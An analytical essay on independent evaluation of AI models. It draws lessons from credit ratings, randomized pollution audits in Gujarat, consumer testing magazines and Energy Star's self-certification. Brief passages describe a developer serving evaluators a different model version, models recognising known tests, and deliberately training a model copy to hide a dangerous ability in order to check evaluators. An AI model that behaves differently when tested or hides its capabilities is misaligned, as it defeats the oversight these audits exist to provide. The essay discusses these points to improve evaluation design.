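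The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would write testing requirements into federal law. Jefferson Public Radio reported in October that it was still waiting for a committee vote. The Illinois act allows the state to accept compliance with a federal law instead, if that law's audits are at least as strict as those in Illinois.

The European Union relies partly on a voluntary Code of Practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models. Companies that sign it promise to have qualified outside evaluators test models that could pose serious risks to society. The companies appoint the evaluators themselves, and may go ahead without them if they search and find nobody qualified. The field has so few experts that this exception could matter a good deal.

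### What a designation could become

The case for designating IVOs is that buyers can't tell good evaluators from bad ones. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients can't know from the outside whether a firm is equipped for the work. Someone with an impressive LinkedIn profile may never have done an audit. Companies looking for an evaluator therefore call one of a few well-known names, so good newcomers struggle to get started. A public list of organizations that had met stated criteria would help if the state checked them properly and removed those that failed.

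ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* reports that Fathom sponsored SB 813, so Fathom has an interest in this argument. But its description of the market fits what evaluators say. Rumman Chowdhury told Fathom that in every engagement, she has to work with the client to define what a good result would be. When the client helps set the pass mark each time, people relying on the results can't compare them across evaluators or tell how demanding each test was.

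The case against IVOs is that they could end up like NRSROs. Regulators first used the category of "nationally recognized" agencies for a limited purpose, in a rule about brokers' capital. The category became valuable because other rule-makers found it convenient. A list of state-approved AI evaluators would be convenient in the same way. An insurer might make an IVO's report a condition of coverage, and a government department might require one from every AI supplier. Companies would then buy the report to get the insurance or the contract, and would have less reason to care about its quality.

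California's legislators seem to have seen part of this danger. Under SB 813, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An audit that guaranteed immunity would have been very valuable to a developer even if the auditor had barely looked at the system. Because the audit isn't conclusive, the developer's opponent can argue that it was superficial, so a thorough audit should help the developer more in court. The law also says that publishing the criteria doesn't amount to a state endorsement of any AI system. That may be legally correct, but a company with a report from a state-designated organization will certainly mention the designation in its advertising.

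### Compulsory audits and the cheapest report

A mandate has a large advantage over any voluntary arrangement because a developer can no longer escape evaluation by refusing every evaluator. A mandate also gives evaluators steadier work. If every large developer needs an audit every year, a firm that loses one client after a harsh report has some chance of replacing it. California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that strong legal requirements can also prevent testing that companies do only to reassure the public.

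Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, expects nearly the opposite. He told the station that organizations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law, which makes it harder for assessors to get the cooperation they need for deeper changes. A company that wants to know whether its model is dangerous will pay for a thorough evaluation, but one that only needs a document to file by a deadline has a strong incentive to hire whoever will produce it most cheaply and with the least trouble.

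Fear of lawsuits makes this worse. Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, warns that an audit report can become a "roadmap" for regulators and evidence in litigation, and it suggests that companies review the role of legal privilege in the audit process. This is ordinary legal advice, but it may lead companies to prefer auditors who put as little as possible in writing.

Both predictions can be right about different companies, and much depends on the consequences of a bad report. The Illinois law puts less pressure on the evaluator than the old rating rules did. Under those rules, some buyers could not buy a bond without an AAA rating. In Illinois a developer must obtain an audit report, but it can keep selling its model after an unfavorable one. The report may embarrass the developer, and a finding that it broke its own framework could lead to a penalty of up to $1 million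 for a first violation. The developer therefore has some reason to want a lenient auditor, but much less than an arranger had when a slightly larger AAA tranche could be worth millions on a single deal.

The 2010 episode points to a different risk for Illinois. By January 2028 several developers will need an auditor at about the same time, from a field that now has a few dozen organizations. If the competent ones decline the work or demand protection from all liability, the state must choose between penalizing companies that can't find an auditor and accepting weak audits. The SEC faced that kind of choice and backed down the day after the law was signed. Illinois has more time to prepare, and could use some of that time to decide how much an auditor stands to lose for a careless report.

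Illinois could also adopt a list of approved auditors like California's. It has made audits compulsory but has not clearly given any agency the power to reject a bad auditor. California is creating that power, although nobody has to hire the evaluators on its list. With a list, Illinois officials could remove an auditor that kept approving everything, but developers would still choose among those left unless the state also adopted something like the pooled funding that Caroline Siegel-Singh recommends. A list would also bring the arrangement closer to the NRSRO system, a danger legislators could limit by giving the audit requirement an expiry date. They would then have to review what the audits had found before renewing it.

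## Auditors assigned at random and paid from a common pool

From 1996, Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, had compulsory audits and a list of approved auditors. The state's High Court introduced the audits because government inspections were failing to keep factories within pollution limits. Each of the more polluting plants had to hire an auditor, who measured its emissions in three seasons and reported to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could lose them for false reports, and could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. A plant that filed no report could lose its water and electricity.

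Hardly anyone trusted the reports. Proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees ($800), but plants said they paid 24,000 on average, and some reports reportedly sold for as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the readings. The board considered the reports too unreliable to use against polluters. Because it never followed up on the audits, the factories sued, unsuccessfully, to have them abolished.

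*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a trial that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the board. The trial changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors, and it is the closest thing to a test of the assignment board that Senator Franken proposed for credit ratings.

### How the trial worked

The trial covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010 the researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

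1. The researchers drew each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of a fee from the plant. This covered the cost of measuring and left a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20 percent of the auditors' visits without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

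The researchers treated the back-check readings as the true emissions. The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same points in the plant with the same methods, typically about ten days after the auditor. They weren't allowed to audit plants of this class, so they had no future business there to lose. Even though the colleges checked only one visit in five, an auditor who invented the readings on ten visits had an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that a college would repeat at least one of them.

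Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants under the old rules, whose auditors did not know this might happen. The researchers could then compare auditors' readings with a second measurement under both systems.

### Readings just below the limit

The legal limit for particulate matter, the fine dust in chimney smoke, was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit and that 73 percent of all plants fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found only 19 percent in that range and 59 percent above the limit.

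The auditors were evidently making up numbers, because their readings clustered just below the limit while the colleges' readings were widely spread. If plants had cleaned their smoke just enough to pass, or the government had set the limit to suit them, the colleges' readings would have clustered there too. The researchers suspect that the auditors chose numbers just below the limit because a very clean result would have attracted more attention. The auditors also reported such numbers for some very clean plants, perhaps because that was cheaper than measuring carefully.

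Across all the pollutants, 29 percent of readings under the old rules falsely showed compliance. The new rules reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent, but didn't eliminate it. For particulate matter, auditors under the new rules still put 39 percent of plants in the band just below the limit, while the colleges found 14 percent there.

Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once, 9 of them in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit when they worked under the new rules, so the difference is unlikely to be due only to more honest auditors volunteering for the trial.

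Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group contributed to the result, and capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces the difference to 0.11. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance, so the improvement came mainly from the dirtiest plants. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the board rarely took severe action over a small violation but threatened closure or cut off the plant's power over 70 percent of the time when its inspectors found more than ten times the limit.

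### Which part of the package mattered?

The first three parts began together because the sample was too small to test them separately, so the trial can't show that paying auditors from a common pool would have worked on its own. Duflo and colleagues doubt that it would. If plants chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. If a lottery assigned the auditors but the fee didn't cover the measurements, auditors would still skip them. Without back-checks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe from the plant.

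Accuracy pay started a year later, so the researchers could look for its effect separately. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules fell during 2009, probably because the plants were becoming cleaner. At the start of 2010 it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to its trend, while reports under the old rules hardly changed. This suggests that auditors had still been understating pollution in the first year and did so less once they were paid for accuracy. But the researchers didn't randomize when accuracy pay began. The new year also brought a new random assignment of auditors, and each auditor had seen how the accuracy formula scored first-year readings, which may have made them more careful even without the pay.

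Tentative evidence also suggests that back-checks work even when the client chooses and pays the auditor. Late in the trial, audit firms whose clients had recently been back-checked became more accurate at plants under the old rules, apparently because they realized that someone could check their work there too.

The researchers ran a second trial alongside this one, in which government inspections rose from about two to about four a year. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), their report for a funder, gives preliminary results. The extra inspections produced more citations, but pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which could be chance. The estimates are too imprecise to show that honest audits work better than frequent inspections.

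Gujarat was also a favorable place to try this. Emissions are physical quantities that a second team can measure again with the same equipment. The board had real power over the plants and had cut off utilities to about 10 percent of them in the year before the trial. The trial lasted only two years, and over a longer period auditors might have learned to collude with the colleges.

### Who would pay into a pool for AI

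The money in Gujarat's pool was raised for the study, so no plant could threaten to stop contributing. Most proposals for a similar pool in AI would take the money from AI companies.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign auditors to audits. Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund run by an independent nonprofit. Leading companies would each contribute perhaps 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or $10 million to $50 million at 2025 spending levels. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators and rotate them after a set period.

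Brundage and colleagues list several other possible sources of money, including compulsory levies, insurers, and businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. They don't recommend any yet, because there is so little evidence on how well each works.

| Arrangement | Who pays in | Who assigns the evaluator | Who could cut off the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal clearinghouse | AI companies that opt in | The clearinghouse | Companies, by staying out |
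| AI Assessment Fund | Leading AI companies and some donors | The fund | Companies, by ceasing to contribute |
| Compulsory levy | Every company the levy covers | Whoever runs the pool | Whoever has the power to repeal the levy |
| Insurance | Insurers, out of premiums | The insurer | The insurer, or a company that changes insurers |
| Business users | Firms that buy AI for high-stakes work | The users or a body acting for them | The users |

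A voluntary pool still gives evaluators some protection. Suppose five companies contribute equally and one leaves because of a harsh report. The pool loses a fifth of its money, and all the evaluators share the loss. If that company had been paying its evaluator directly, the evaluator would have lost the whole contract. But the pool's managers also have to worry about losing contributors, and they could quietly stop assigning the evaluator that wrote the harsh report. The managers would need protection from contributors too, such as an assignment rule that they can't change after a bad report.

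Another problem with letting companies opt in is that those with the most to hide are the least likely to join. Even in Gujarat, where plants risked losing their electricity, 28 percent of plants in the trial filed no audit in 2009. Some had closed or claimed to be exempt, but Duflo and colleagues found signs that, among plants under the old rules, especially dirty ones were avoiding the audits.

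A compulsory levy would prevent companies from leaving the pool, but it would depend more on the government. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence, and gives this as a reason to oversee private auditors rather than rely on agencies to do the testing. The same influence could reach a federal clearinghouse, especially if officials could change its list of auditors.

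Insurers have more reason than most to want an accurate evaluation, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But an insurer's losses stop at the limit of its policy. If it has promised to pay at most $500 million, it loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $500 million or $50 billion, so it has little reason to pay for tests that distinguish between the two. Koivula and Tlaie add that insuring AI is difficult because its risks could affect the whole world at once, and that stronger liability laws would have to come first. Two of the many people who signed the paper by Brundage and colleagues worked for the AI Underwriting Company, which might benefit if insurers took on this role.

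Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now but says that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources", AFP reported. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, the company had already proposed this in June 2026. The commitment concerns where the money comes from, so a pool would satisfy it even if each company still picked its own evaluator.

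The pool's size also matters, because a pool that pays much less than the companies do would struggle to attract good evaluators. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation, an average of at least $200 million a year. That is at least four times the most that Koivula and Tlaie expected any one company to contribute, though the two sums don't cover exactly the same things.

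### How to back-check an AI evaluation

In the simplest back-check, a second team would repeat a random selection of the first team's tests. The second team would need the same version of the model with the same settings and tools, so the company would have to preserve that version and give the team access to it.

AI models also don't give the same answer every time. If a model's true success rate is 70 percent and each attempt is independent, two honest evaluators who each run 20 tasks could easily differ by five tasks, or 25 percentage points. With 400 attempts each, they would rarely differ by more than about 6 percentage points. A back-check can expose invented or badly recorded results as long as the tests are cheap enough to run hundreds of times.

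Repeating an evaluator's tests wouldn't reveal that it had chosen easy ones. Gujarat's colleges took their samples where the auditors had, so they might have missed a hidden second pipe. To find an AI evaluator's omissions, a second team would have to investigate the same risk with its own methods, and the two teams might then disagree even if both were honest. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results become more variable as evaluators move from testing a model to testing a whole system or several AI agents working together.

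Paying AI evaluators for accuracy would be risky under these conditions. In Gujarat, the rules fixed the list of pollutants, so auditors could earn the bonus only by measuring them properly. An AI evaluator that earned more by agreeing with a second team would tend to choose standard tests over unusual ones, even though the unusual ones might be more likely to reveal a new danger.

Paying auditors for accuracy might also conflict with the AI Evaluator Forum's September letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which rules out payments that depend on the findings. The signatories presumably meant to rule out rewards for favorable findings. A bonus for matching a back-check rewards accuracy whether or not the findings are favorable, but a strict reader could still object to it.

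Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, in which the inspector's employer secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. This may work better for AI than for factories. A developer could train a copy of a model to hide a dangerous ability and include that copy among the models an evaluator examines. An evaluator that missed the ability would struggle to blame chance or a difference of opinion. The test would need the developer's help or a model that anyone can modify, and it would show only whether the evaluator can find the kinds of faults that someone thought to plant.

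AI evaluators also do far fewer evaluations than Gujarat's auditors did audits. If an evaluator falsified all three of its evaluations in a year, checking a random 20 percent of all evaluations would catch at least one of the three about half the time, even if every check were conclusive. Matching the 89 percent chance in the Gujarat example would require checking more than half of all evaluations.

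### Drawing lots among a few specialists

In its first year, the Gujarat trial could draw on 42 audit firms that did broadly the same work. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluation of the most advanced AI. METR had between 21 and 50 employees, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. SecureBio concentrates on biological risks. Assigning these groups by lottery would be fair, but it could send Apollo to assess a bioweapons risk, which would not be very useful.

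Within each specialty there might be two or three qualified evaluators, or only one. With two, the same evaluator would return to the same company about half the time, but its chance of returning wouldn't depend on what it had reported. Even a small lottery can therefore remove most of the reward for leniency, provided the company has to admit whoever is selected. With only one evaluator, there is no lottery, and any protection has to come from a guaranteed fee and right of access.

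AI companies can currently refuse evaluators access. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the field, argues that the AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard can't stop evaluators from worrying about future access while they write their reports. Compulsory assignment would address that worry directly. He also says the standard's employment check misses pending job offers, a gap that compulsory assignment would do less to close.

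A lottery also can't add variety that the pool lacks. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that many of the forum's twelve members have overlapping staff and advisers, and that many grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement much concerned with AI catastrophe. If the members also share assumptions about which dangers are serious, their reports will be much the same even if a different member is drawn each year. Including evaluators from other backgrounds, such as computer security or accounting, would make the draw more meaningful, though they would need time to learn the work.

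Rotating evaluators too often would waste the available expertise. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in fields where getting to know a client takes a long time, and AI is surely one of them. An evaluator with a fixed three-year term that the company could not shorten or renew would have time to learn how the company works, and could write a harsh report in the first year without losing the job for the remaining two.

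Government institutes could do the back-checks, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. The UK's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff, more than METR and Apollo combined, and doesn't compete with them for fees. But for now, a company could refuse the back-check too.

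## Consumer testing paid for by readers

A consumer magazine that tests washing machines buys them in shops, pays for the tests and sells the results to its readers, so it needs neither the manufacturers' money nor their permission. Consumer Reports in the United States, Which? in Britain and Stiftung Warentest in Germany have all worked roughly this way for more than sixty years.

Consumer Reports began in 1936 as Consumers Union, whose founders had left an older testing group after a strike. The sociologist Michael Young started Which? in 1957 with a small group of volunteers. The German parliament established Stiftung Warentest in 1964 to give consumers impartial information.

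### Where the money comes from

| | Consumer Reports | Which? | Stiftung Warentest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Nonprofit corporation | Charity that owns a trading company | Foundation |
| Sales to readers | 85 percent of operating income, including other sales | Just under three quarters of income | Magazines, books and paid web content |
| Donations, grants and public money | 15 percent | Less than 0.1 percent | Yearly federal grant, ended in 2023 |
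| Investments | $32 million gain, counted separately | 1.5 percent, before gains on sales | Income from an endowment |
| Logo licences and referral fees | No separate figure | Included in the 25 percent that isn't subscriptions | Logo licences |

Consumer Reports' *Financials* put its operating income at $244.4 million in the year to May 2025. Which?'s *Annual Report and Financial Statements of the Consumers' Association* (2025) put its income at £83.7 million in the year to June 2025. Which? had 500,063 members, so it loses almost no income when one cancels over a review. An AI evaluator with five clients could lose a large share of its income if one left.

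Stiftung Warentest had a single large backer, the German government, which could threaten to cut its yearly grant after a test that embarrassed an important exporter. Germany dealt with this by giving the foundation capital instead, including €100 million in 2016 and 2017. According to the foundation's *Jahresbericht 2016*, the consumer minister, Heiko Maas, said this would let it work even more independently. At a return of 3 percent, €100 million brings in €3 million a year, regardless of whether the government likes the foundation's tests. *Jahresbericht 2023* (2023) reports that the last federal grant came in 2023. The state still has some influence, since the foundation's statutes, the *Satzung* (2016), require its founder's consent to set up new institutions.

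Consumer Reports has built up a similar financial reserve. Its investments of about $364 million would cover roughly eighteen months of operating costs, which probably helps it withstand legal threats from manufacturers.

### A lawnmower test from start to finish

In 2023 Stiftung Warentest published a test of battery-powered lawnmowers. It plans such tests using readers' suggestions, staff ideas, market research and discussions with other testing organizations. For each test it surveys what is on sale, sets selection criteria and picks the models, in this case ten rotary mowers and two reel mowers. Makers therefore don't choose who evaluates their products, and one that expects a bad result can't avoid the test by finding a more lenient magazine.

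The foundation then buys the mowers anonymously from retailers. If makers supplied them, they could send carefully checked mowers with better batteries than customers get. Anonymous purchase answers part of the fourth question, about what the evaluator may see. It also costs money. Consumer Reports had $2.9 million worth of test cars on its books in May 2025. The foundation can't tell from one or two mowers how much quality varies between units, and buying them doesn't give it access to the maker's internal records of fires and returns.

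Next the foundation drafts a test programme, which sets out what the laboratory will measure and how. Makers have a say at this stage. An advisory board of specialists discusses the draft, and the foundation sends the final programme to the companies whose products it has chosen. Industry also has seats on the foundation's Kuratorium, a standing body that considers planned tests. The Federation of German Industries (BDI) has a guideline for its members on the Kuratorium and includes it in a handbook for experts (BDI, 2016). Another BDI publication, *Wie berufene Industrieexperten zur Optimierung der Beratung in Fachbeiräten der Stiftung Warentest*, encourages industry experts on the advisory boards to suggest products and independent laboratories.

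Makers know things about mowers that testers don't, such as which faults appear after five years. They will also object to criteria that favor a competitor. But they may all prefer a programme without a tough durability test, in which case none of them will argue for one on shoppers' behalf. As a safeguard, the foundation makes the final decision, which gives a clear answer to the third question, about scope and criteria.

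The foundation selects and pays an independent laboratory to run the tests. The durability test for the mowers was meant to simulate ten years of use, but one mower caught fire and destroyed the test rig and several other machines. Nobody could establish the cause. The foundation published the rest of the results on schedule and left out the durability verdicts. Another tester might have been tempted to play up the fire to please readers, or to omit it to please a manufacturer.

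Before grading the products, the foundation tells the makers what the laboratory measured. This provides a limited check on the evaluator: a maker can point out that someone used the wrong setting, but it can't bargain over the grade, which hasn't been set yet. The foundation then weights the measurements to produce an overall grade from "very good" to "unsatisfactory".

The weights a tester gives its scores can affect the ranking more than readers may realize. Suppose mower A scores 1.8 for cutting and 3.0 for its battery, while mower B scores 2.6 and 1.6. Lower scores are better, as in German schools. If cutting counts for 60 percent of the total, B wins by 2.20 to 2.28. If it counts for 70 percent, A wins by 2.16 to 2.30. Both weightings are reasonable, so a tester paid by the maker of A could favor it by choosing the second, without falsifying any measurements. It therefore helps that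 neither maker pays for the test.

Finally, the foundation publishes the results without asking the makers' permission. This is also when it raises money for the testing, mostly by selling magazines and web access to readers.

### What courts require of testers

Makers can sue over ratings they dislike. In 1975 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a ski-binding maker's suit against Stiftung Warentest over a poor rating. The court required comparative tests to be neutral, expert and objective. To be objective, the tester had to make an honest effort to get things right, but the court accepted that a careful tester could still be wrong. Within those limits, the tester had wide discretion over which products to choose, how to test them and how to present the results, as long as its decisions were defensible.

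American law protects testers even more. In 1970 Consumer Reports wrote that instruments heard through a pair of Bose loudspeakers "tended to wander about the room". Bose sued, and a trial judge found the statement false because the testers had actually heard the sound move along the wall between the speakers. In *Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984), the Supreme Court upheld an appeal court's ruling for the magazine. Bose had to show that the magazine knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true, and a badly chosen phrase didn't prove that.

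Stiftung Warentest lost a more recent case. In 2013 it gave a Ritter Sport hazelnut chocolate its worst grade because, it said, the label called an artificial flavoring, piperonal, natural. The foundation had inferred that the piperonal was artificial without showing how the manufacturer's supplier made it, and in 2014 courts in Munich barred it from repeating the claim. The court's broad tolerance for a tester's judgments didn't extend to a factual accusation the tester couldn't support.

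These rulings push testers to keep good records and separate what they measured from what they concluded. But almost all the pressure comes from manufacturers, so fear of lawsuits does more to prevent unfairly harsh reviews than overly favorable ones. The maker of a dangerous heater won't sue because its grade was too high, and a reader who buys the heater would struggle to prove that the magazine was careless.

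### The child seats that didn't fail

In January 2007 Consumer Reports published crash tests of twelve infant car seats. Only two did well, and some of the others came off their bases or failed badly in other ways. The magazine said its side-impact test represented a car being hit at 38 miles per hour.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, checked the data and found that the test conditions represented a crash at more than 70 miles per hour. When it repeated the test at the speed Consumer Reports had claimed, the seats stayed on their bases. Consumer Reports withdrew the article about two weeks after publishing it and later blamed a misunderstanding with the outside laboratory that ran the tests.

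Some simple physics makes the mistake clear. When a moving car hits a stationary one of the same weight and the two move off together, the second car reaches about half the first car's speed. To imitate a 38 mph collision, a laboratory should therefore jolt the seat by about 19 mph. A 38 mph jolt represents a collision at about 76 mph.

Independence from industry didn't protect Consumer Reports from this error. An organization that sells magazines may look less hard for mistakes in a frightening result than in a dull one, though nobody has shown that this happened here. A second test, by the regulator, did protect readers. The regulator could do it quickly because anyone could buy the seats.

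Uri Simonsohn, a behavioral scientist, used the episode to measure how much shoppers rely on experts. Well-reviewed products are normally good, so when their prices rise, it's hard to tell whether buyers are responding to the review or to the quality. Here the two could be separated, because the retracted ratings had almost no relation to how safe the seats were. *Lessons from an "Oops" at Consumer Reports* (2011) compares online auctions of infant seats before the report, during the two weeks when people believed it, and after the retraction. Buyers responded to the ratings until Consumer Reports withdrew them, then promptly stopped.

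This is good evidence that an evaluator's mistake can move a market within days. It is weaker evidence that retractions work in general, because this one came quickly, the news media covered it heavily, and some people who bought a seat in February had probably never seen the January report. An AI evaluator that discovers an error six months after companies have built products on a model shouldn't expect its correction to work as well.

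### Readers who don't pay

Test results, like the credit ratings that investors used to photocopy, are hard to sell because people can get them for free. A subscriber tells a neighbor which dishwasher won, newspapers report the result, and the neighbor never subscribes. Suppose testing a group of dishwashers costs £100,000 and 50,000 people would pay £4 each for the results. The results are worth £200,000 to them, but if four in five find out for free, the magazine collects only £40,000, so it doesn't run the test.

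All three organizations are losing readers. Membership fell by about 5 percent at Consumer Reports and 4.1 percent at Which? in their latest financial years. Average sales of Stiftung Warentest's magazine, *test*, fell from 438,000 copies in 2014 to 312,000 in 2023, although the foundation's income from paid web content more than doubled over the same period. When a chatbot summarizes a magazine's test, people can get the results without paying for them, and Which? says that people increasingly find reviews and advice through AI.

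Testing organizations can save money by testing products jointly. In 2023 Stiftung Warentest tested televisions, smartphones, headphones and other products with foreign partners, which let it include more models. But several magazines may then repeat the same laboratory's mistake, and a reader who consults two of them will think they reached the same result independently.

Consumer testers can also look for other income. Which?'s *Who we are* explains that a company whose product earns an endorsement can pay to use the Which? name in its marketing, and that Which? gets commission from some retailers when readers follow its links. Commission and licence fees are part of the £21 million Which? earned from sources other than subscriptions, up from £18 million a year earlier. That £21 million is three times the trading company's £7 million profit, so Which? would struggle to replace it.

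These licence fees bring back part of the conflict that reader funding was meant to avoid. Which? tells businesses that a "Best Buy" licence gave the appliance maker AEG an 800 percent return on its investment, and that companies renew 68.7 percent of licences. Which?'s *Make your business* lists LG and SharkNinja, which make the kinds of products Which? reviews, among the brands Which? works with. A licence is still less dangerous than a rating fee, because the maker pays only after the test and a product that did badly can't get a licence at any price. But each extra Best Buy is another licence Which? can sell, so it has a financial reason to lower its standards slightly and to test products whose makers advertise heavily.

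Referral fees create a different temptation, which is to encourage readers to buy something. According to Which?'s *Affiliates Drive ready-to-buy customers directly to you*, the payments depend on performance. The website earns nothing from a reader who learns that her old vacuum cleaner is good enough, or that none of the new ones is worth buying.

Which? tries to keep commercial income from influencing its testers. *Our statement of editorial independence* says that a separate team sells the licences after the editorial staff have reached their verdicts, and that commission has no effect on which products Which? covers. US rules now require rating agencies to separate sales from analysis in a similar way. The separation at Which? doesn't extend to the chief executive, whose bonus, £129,872 in the latest year, depended on organization-wide objectives. Which? measures its success partly by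 revenue and profit.

Refusing to sell licences wouldn't stop companies from quoting reviews in advertising. In 1983 a US appeal court lifted an injunction that had stopped a vacuum-cleaner maker from quoting Consumer Reports in its commercials. Stiftung Warentest has required licences since 2013, which lets it control how companies quote its grades and also earns it money. There is no good evidence that licences have inflated anyone's grades. Researchers could look for inflation in the joint tests, where several magazines grade the same measurements. If the magazines that sell licences regularly gave higher grades than those that don't, differences in laboratory testing couldn't be the reason, because the measurements are shared.

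### Buying AI models like any other customer

An evaluator can open an ordinary account and buy access to a public AI model, often for much less than a product tester pays for a lawnmower. Anonymity matters because a company could serve a better version to accounts it knows belong to evaluators. Meta has already put a version of a model on a leaderboard that differed from the one it released to the public.

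Artificial Analysis compares AI models on ability, speed and price. Its founders told the podcast *Latent Space* that, as a check, the company runs its tests through accounts registered under names that don't identify it. A large difference in success rates between a known account and an anonymous one on a few hundred tasks is unlikely to be due to chance.

An AI model is harder to buy anonymously than a mower, though. The company runs the model on its own computers and sees every request, so it may recognize a well-known test no matter who sends it. It can also change the model the day after the test, whereas a mower stays the same after it is sold. An evaluator testing whether a model will help with a cyberattack also looks much like an attacker, so the company may reasonably close the evaluator's account.

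Some AI products aren't available to ordinary shoppers. In February 2025 Vals AI, a company that tests AI on professional work, published a comparison of tools for lawyers, which their makers mostly sell to law firms by contract. The makers took part voluntarily and could withdraw before publication. LexisNexis withdrew, so readers couldn't tell whether its tool had done badly. A consumer magazine that let makers withdraw would soon have few bad products to report.

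Both companies publish many of their results online for free, which avoids the problem of readers who don't pay but means they need another source of income. Artificial Analysis sells subscriptions to more detailed research, mainly to businesses, and private testing to AI companies. Its founders say that nobody can pay for a place in the public rankings. Vals AI sells evaluation services and licenses sets of test questions that are separate from those used in its rankings. The licensed questions are most useful to companies training or adjusting an AI model.

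AI developers are among the customers of Artificial Analysis and an obvious market for Vals AI, so both companies are more like Which?, with its licences, than like a magazine funded only by subscriptions. But Which? publishes audited accounts, and readers can calculate from them that about a quarter of its income comes from sources other than subscribers. Artificial Analysis and Vals AI are private companies and don't have to tell readers what share of their income comes from the developers they rank.

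Even an AI evaluator funded entirely by subscriptions would probably neglect some important risks, because people pay for information that helps them choose what to buy. In 2023, the topics that readers most often paid for individually on Stiftung Warentest's website were vacuum cleaners, mattresses and washing machines. A business that subscribes to AI rankings wants to know which model writes the best code for the money, and it has little reason to pay for a test of whether that model could help a stranger make a weapon. Stiftung Warentest uses its general income for some work that benefits people other than its readers, such as inspecting manufacturers' working conditions about twice a year. An AI evaluator could do the same, but dangerous-capability tests would then compete for money with the tests that bring in subscribers.

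A subscriber-funded evaluator also cannot buy a model before its release, when a warning would be most useful. It could still help check the work of evaluators to whom companies give early access. Once the model is on sale, an outsider with an ordinary account could repeat some of their tests, much as the road safety regulator repeated the crash tests. This would require the early evaluators to publish enough detail for others to repeat their tests, and the company to say what it had changed in the model since those tests.

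## Self-certification and covert testing in the Energy Star program

If outsiders can re-test a product once it is on sale, a labeling program could let manufacturers test their own products first and concentrate on catching those who lie. Energy Star, the US government's label for energy-efficient products, worked roughly this way until 2011, but it did little to catch manufacturers who lied.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) created the Energy Star label in 1992, and the Department of Energy began helping run it in 1996. A manufacturer that uses the label claims its product performs at least as well as comparable ones while using less energy. The product generally has to be 10 to 25 percent more efficient than the federal minimum. By 2009 the label covered over 40,000 models, according to *Energy Star Program* (2010), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which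 investigates federal programs for Congress. Like a bond rating, the label was worth money apart from the information it carried, because federal agencies had to favor products that had it and about $300 million of public money was going into rebates for efficient appliances.

To use the Energy Star label, a maker signed an agreement and sent in its product's energy figures. Makers of compact fluorescent bulbs had to include results from an accredited laboratory, but a refrigerator maker could report its own figures. ACHR News reported that EPA hadn't wanted to create a bottleneck that would keep efficient products off the market. Officials relied largely on companies to report competitors that broke the rules, and this sometimes worked. After competitors complained about LG's refrigerators, the Energy Department eventually ordered LG to take the label off some of them, and LG and the department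 went to court over how to test them.

### Twenty products that didn't exist

In June 2009 GAO began testing the program with four manufacturers it had invented, which had websites, rented mailboxes and cell phones. All four became Energy Star partners within two weeks. Nobody called them or visited their addresses. They could download the label before any of their products had been approved.

GAO then submitted 20 fictitious products with energy figures that met the program's requirements. Graham's *Energy Star Approval Gets Tougher* quotes Jonathan Meyer, one of the investigators, who said they started with fairly common products and tried odder ones after the common ones got through without any real scrutiny. By March 2010 the program had approved 15 products and rejected two, and it never responded about the other three.

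| What the program required | Approved | Rejected | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker's word (16 products) | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| Verification by an outsider (4 products) | 1 | 2 | 1 |

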